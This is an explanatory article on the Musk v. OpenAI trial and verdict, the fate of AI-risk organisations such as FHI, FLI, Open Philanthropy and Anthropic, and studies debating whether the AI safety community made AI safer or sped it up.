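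The following March OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited their profits, and the non-profit remained in charge of it. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and he declined.

### What Musk claimed in court

Musk based his case on charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the charitable purpose the donor intended. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to donate by promising that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and had then broken the trust and enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, of helping them. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation, remove both men, and order the payment of more than $100 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm. Most reports of the trial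 put his donations at $38 million, somewhat less than OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was never a binding agreement to remain a non-profit, and that advanced AI cost too much for donations to cover, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They argued that Musk was suing to hold back a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023, and that he had never fulfilled his promise of $1 billion.

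In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion before a trial. She called the central question, whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a "toss-up". She considered the founders' emails highly suggestive but not enough by themselves, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026 she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had made the promise.

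The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Testimony added little about what the founders had agreed in 2015. After two weeks, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no document, text message or contract that settled the question, so the jurors mostly had to decide whether to believe Musk or Altman.

Several witnesses made Altman harder to believe. Former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described concerns about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Toner had been a colleague of Karnofsky's in 2015. Their evidence was about Altman's brief removal in 2023, so it has little direct bearing on the founding. But the "Honest Thoughts" email shows that two of his co-founders already had trouble trusting his judgement in 2017. The same correspondence also hurt Musk's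 credibility, because it showed him planning a for-profit OpenAI that he would control.

### A verdict on timing

The judge had split the trial into two parts, the first on whether OpenAI was liable and the second on what it would have to do if it was. The second part was already under way on 18 May. An expert for Musk had been testifying for an hour that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations when a clerk interrupted to tell the judge that the jury had reached a verdict, Schrager reported in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper. The nine jurors had deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

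American law limits how long people have to sue after they know, or should know, that someone has harmed them. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jurors decided that any harm to him came before those dates. The advance copy he received in March 2019 is strong evidence that he knew about the for-profit company by then, though it doesn't show whether the changes that mattered most came later.

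Following the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so they never decided whether Altman and Brockman had made a promise or broken one. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only question was when the two men had enriched themselves. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jury had recognised the lawsuit as an after-the-fact invention. Both statements went further than the verdict, which cleared OpenAI of Musk's claims but supported neither man's account of its founding.

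The jury was advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's. She immediately adopted the verdict and said substantial evidence supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Musk promised to appeal but could not do so in the usual way, because other parts of the case were unfinished. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which would let him appeal at once. By 10 August she had not issued one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The xAI appeal that some headlines announced that summer was in a different case, about trade secrets. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal.

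The unresolved claims concern competition and have little to do with the founders' promises. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing other laboratories. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, given the fierce competition in AI. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to try to settle the whole dispute. A judge in Texas has set 15 March 2027 for another trial, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of using its agreement with Apple to keep competing chatbots off the iPhone.

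## 2018–2026: what became of the organisations and how their work is judged

Of the six organisations, FHI has closed, MIRI has given up most of the research it was known for, and OpenAI has become one of the world's most valuable companies. Several people who left OpenAI run Anthropic, a competitor. Academics have begun to study the community around these organisations, and its members disagree about whether it made advanced AI safer or only made it arrive sooner.

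### The closure of FHI

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff. Open Philanthropy had become its main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start an AI governance programme, which grew into FHI's biggest team.

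The institute now had money but could not easily spend it. The faculty had little capacity to process appointments, and FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. One of its administrators jokingly defined a unit of work, the "Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

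In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Many junior researchers also left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also blames the institute. He says its leaders neglected university politics, made several serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure after FHI had outgrown it. He gives only FHI's side, with no statement from the faculty about why it imposed the freeze.

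### Public campaigns and a new name

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell, Bengio, and two founders of CSER, Tallinn and Huw Price. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little and wanted an indefinite halt, which MIRI now campaigns for. No pause followed, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

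In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which provided an endowment. In October 2025 FLI published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. FLI also still campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

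Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said its mission was the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It said in a press release that it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, and had moved from working mainly with Good Ventures to advising several large donors. It was by far the most important funder of work on AI risk. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff put its grants in that field at $330 million by 2023.

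### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its early AI grants, each led OpenAI's safety team for a time before leaving. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that later set up a separate organisation to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. The company makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI.

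Two of the main donors to AI safety invested in Anthropic, a company that was building advanced AI. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large investment round, worth $124 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested.

### Studies of the AI safety community

In a 2024 study in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four activities they examined: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

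These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university group, finds the online forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student joins a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety research that other members have posted. The notes to a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

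Explaining how people came to hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. Climate scientists also have forecasts, prizes and careers that depend on their subject. Ahmed and her colleagues did not study other groups concerned about AI in any depth, so they could not show that this group was unusually closed. Their stronger point was that its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. A politician who hears the same warning from all three may think that independent experts agree, even though those experts learned it from the same group.

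*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives examples of the influence of such warnings. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for AI. His appointment is weaker evidence of the community's influence than the speech, because he was a leading AI scientist long before he took up the subject of AI risk.

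In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied how effective altruists decided that AI safety deserved their money. They compared it with two of the movement's other causes, tropical diseases and meat grown from cells. For the part on AI, they drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 and 15 later ones. Donors who wanted to fight malaria could estimate what it cost to save a life, but donors to AI safety had no comparable measurements and few established experts to consult, so they paid to create the expertise. They justified this more by how much good the work might do than by evidence that it would succeed.

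Two of the interviews suggest why computer scientists' enthusiasm or indifference is not a reliable guide to the risk. A graduate student had rejected the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people, which has no bearing on how likely an AI disaster is. A professor was staying away from AI safety because he said he would stop getting funding and could support fewer students, which also has no bearing on the danger.

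People inside the field make some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes the community had made, they often said it was too insular, relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, lacked independent thought, and had long ignored government policy. There was no consensus. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths, such as peer review, since much of the field's work appears on forums that do not require it.

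### The distance between AI safety and AI ethics

Research on the present harms that Kate Crawford had written about in 2016, such as biased software, became known as AI ethics and developed separately from AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems is appealing but conflicts with how people in AI safety usually think and talk about their field. Research on biased courtroom software would qualify under that definition.

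Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the gap between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. They then looked at who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

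They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the reason is that a collaboration across the gap counts against each field separately and only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations across the gap, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

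(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. The separation is therefore real, but the method overstates it. Half of the 4,564 authors had written papers with keywords from both fields. Because the calculation works only with two groups, the 83.1 per cent figure must either leave these people out or assign each of them to one side.

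Roytburg and Miller also claim that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and compared the results with a version of the network in which they had shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random:

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
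| Chains that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The percentages for the best-connected authors are only slightly higher than chance, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network rather than the divide. The difference in the last row is better evidence of a barrier. None of these figures measures hostility or how much of the other's work each side reads. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals and preprints, which matters because the field publishes so much online.

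### Gebru's criticism and the replies

Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, attacked effective altruism a few weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male and said it had gained alarming influence in Silicon Valley. She said it was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

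Gebru was right about who belonged to the movement. A 2019 survey that Taillandier and colleagues cite found that effective altruists were mostly white, male and aged 25 to 34. But the same interviews suggest they were less united than she implied. One researcher at Open Philanthropy described a "disconnect" between leaders who had become interested in existential risk and the rest of the community.

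The related charge, that existential risk distracts from present harms, is harder to support for the years before ChatGPT. Campos and Schiff point out that AI ethics had unusual success with governments for such a new subject, and that official AI strategies very commonly include long sections on it. Governments have paid much more attention to extreme risks since 2023, so the two subjects could be competing now.

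Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from the other side, that engineers often cannot turn demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model. They think the two fields need each other. For example, people auditing a system for bias could use the methods that safety researchers have developed for examining the inner workings of a neural network.

### Whether the organisations sped up AI

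Some people who have worked on AI risk for years agree with Gebru's accusation about a race. Each new laboratory gave the others a reason to hurry, and those who agree with her can point out that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic with Tallinn's money.

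Altman made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive for saying this, since Yudkowsky was one of his fiercest critics, but the part about DeepMind's funding is true.

Some participants regret what they did. Experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* commonly said that the community had made a mistake by supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race. Others thought that calling for a pause had been a mistake. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because its staff seriously doubted whether it had done more good than harm, given the opportunities it had to help speed up AI.

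Moskovitz has defended the grant to OpenAI. As Campos and Schiff summarise his reply, OpenAI would not have failed without the $30 million. It would have raised the money slightly earlier or from someone else, so the grant made little difference to the speed of AI and may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. He was applying a rule that effective altruists use for all donations:

effect of a grant = what happened with it − what would have happened without it

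The grant may have been more than a fifth of everything OpenAI received as a non-profit, which would have been a lot to raise from other donors. But by early 2018 investors were already keener than donors to fund OpenAI, and without the grant it might have turned to investors sooner. So Moskovitz is probably right that the money did little to speed up AI.

There is less evidence that the grant bought lasting influence. Helen Toner, Karnofsky's former colleague, was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision last because OpenAI's staff and investors opposed it.

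It is harder to argue that the founding of OpenAI made no difference. After it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the largest technology companies hugely increased their spending. If nobody else would have released a similar product at about that time, OpenAI brought the race forward. Transformer notes that a university could in theory have made OpenAI's 2018 advances, because less than a decade ago a language model needed only a handful of processors. OpenAI's work may therefore not have been far ahead of what others could do. But no university made those advances, and Google, which had far more computers than OpenAI, released a rival to ChatGPT only after ChatGPT had become popular.

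People who favoured working inside the laboratories had another argument that did not depend on what would have happened without OpenAI. According to Campos and Schiff, Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky were less pessimistic than MIRI about how hard it would be to make AI safe, and they expected AI to improve gradually. Researchers could then learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrived, but only if they had access to the best models, which companies owned.

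The laboratories have produced a lot of safety research. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary study by two doctoral students in social science, maps 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more of these papers than any other institution, though they worked with outsiders less than universities did. Researchers with more than one affiliation, often people who had moved between universities and companies, made up less than 10 per cent of all authors but more than 60 per cent of the quarter who most often linked other authors to each other.

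The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists popular in the field. One reader objected that a single training programme had contributed to about 185 papers. A larger sample might therefore give a different picture. Even a complete count could not show that safety research had kept up with the systems' growing abilities.

The disagreement depends mostly on how difficult the safety problem is. Some people in the field hope to improve language models until they can do most of the safety research themselves. If that works, having careful people at the leading companies helps, and losing some time is acceptable. Yudkowsky expects this plan to fail, perhaps disastrously, in which case the lost time matters far more than anything the companies have published. Campos and Schiff add that funders have little feedback to learn from. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant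 prevented, whereas environmental campaigners can measure water quality or emissions.

The heads of several laboratories have since called for slower progress themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

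The contrast with Zuckerberg gives some support to the view that people worried about the risks should run the leading laboratories. But Musk, Altman and Amodei had all founded laboratories that added to the competition they now wanted to restrain. The use of outside evaluators was the only one of Amodei's proposals that Anthropic committed itself to without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company has to slow down to keep that promise.
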